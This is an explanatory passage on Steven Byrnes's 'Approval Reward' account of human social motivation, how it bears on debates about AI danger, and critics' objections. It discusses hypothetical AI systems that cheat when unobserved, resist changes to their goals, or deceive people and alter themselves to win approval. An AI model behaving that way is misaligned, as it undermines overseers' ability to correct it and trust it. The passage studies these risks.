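Byrnes doesn't think that ordinary rewards would have this effect on a machine. He expects that if a programmer secretly pressed a reward button whenever they saw a robot follow a rule, the robot would learn to want to be noticed following rules, and would cheat when it could. He argues that human approval works differently because the brain's reward system responds to a person's own thoughts, so someone can feel ashamed of a selfish motive that their friends can't see.

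Byrnes uses this drive, which he calls Approval Reward, to explain why AI researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI will be. In theory, an agent that pursues a fixed goal should resist any change to the goal, because a changed agent would no longer pursue it. People, however, are often glad when their values change, since their friends may admire them for it. People also tend to carry out long plans because each step feels good now, as when someone saving for a car is already proud of saving. Byrnes thinks researchers who expect AI to be reasonable are picturing a mind with Approval Reward, while those who expect it to be ruthless are picturing one without it.

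He expects the ruthless kind. Language models imitate people and so show some of the same behaviour, but he is unsure how long this will last and doubts that they will lead to human-level AI. An agent built mainly on reinforcement learning would have the drive only if programmers put it in, and nobody yet knows how to do that. No experiment has tested these predictions.

Critics have attacked the account from several sides:

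- The idea may be too elastic. If it can explain saving for a car, it can explain almost anything, and one critic could not see what it predicts that a rival theory would not.
- People may be more ruthless than Byrnes allows, especially towards outsiders whose approval they don't need.
- Developers may be able to build very capable systems that never pursue a goal ruthlessly, as some critics think they already do. Byrnes replies that imitation can't take AI far beyond what people know, and that the programs that are superhuman at Go do pursue a single goal relentlessly.
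- An AI with the drive might deceive people or alter itself to get more approval. People can't edit their own minds, and they find it hard to fool everyone for long.

Byrnes shares the last worry. He strongly doubts that Approval Reward would work in a very powerful AI, and does not present it as a solution.

Psychologists also disagree about how much of people's concern with norms is inborn. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, Heyes argues that cultural evolution explains the evidence better than the theory that people inherit mental machinery specialised for rules. Byrnes's drive concerns other people's feelings more than rules, so Heyes is not arguing against it. But if much of the machinery comes from culture, programmers who managed to copy the drive would still have to give the AI a suitable upbringing. Byrnes sees a similar difficulty, since an AI would not grow up in a human body, at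 human speed, among people.
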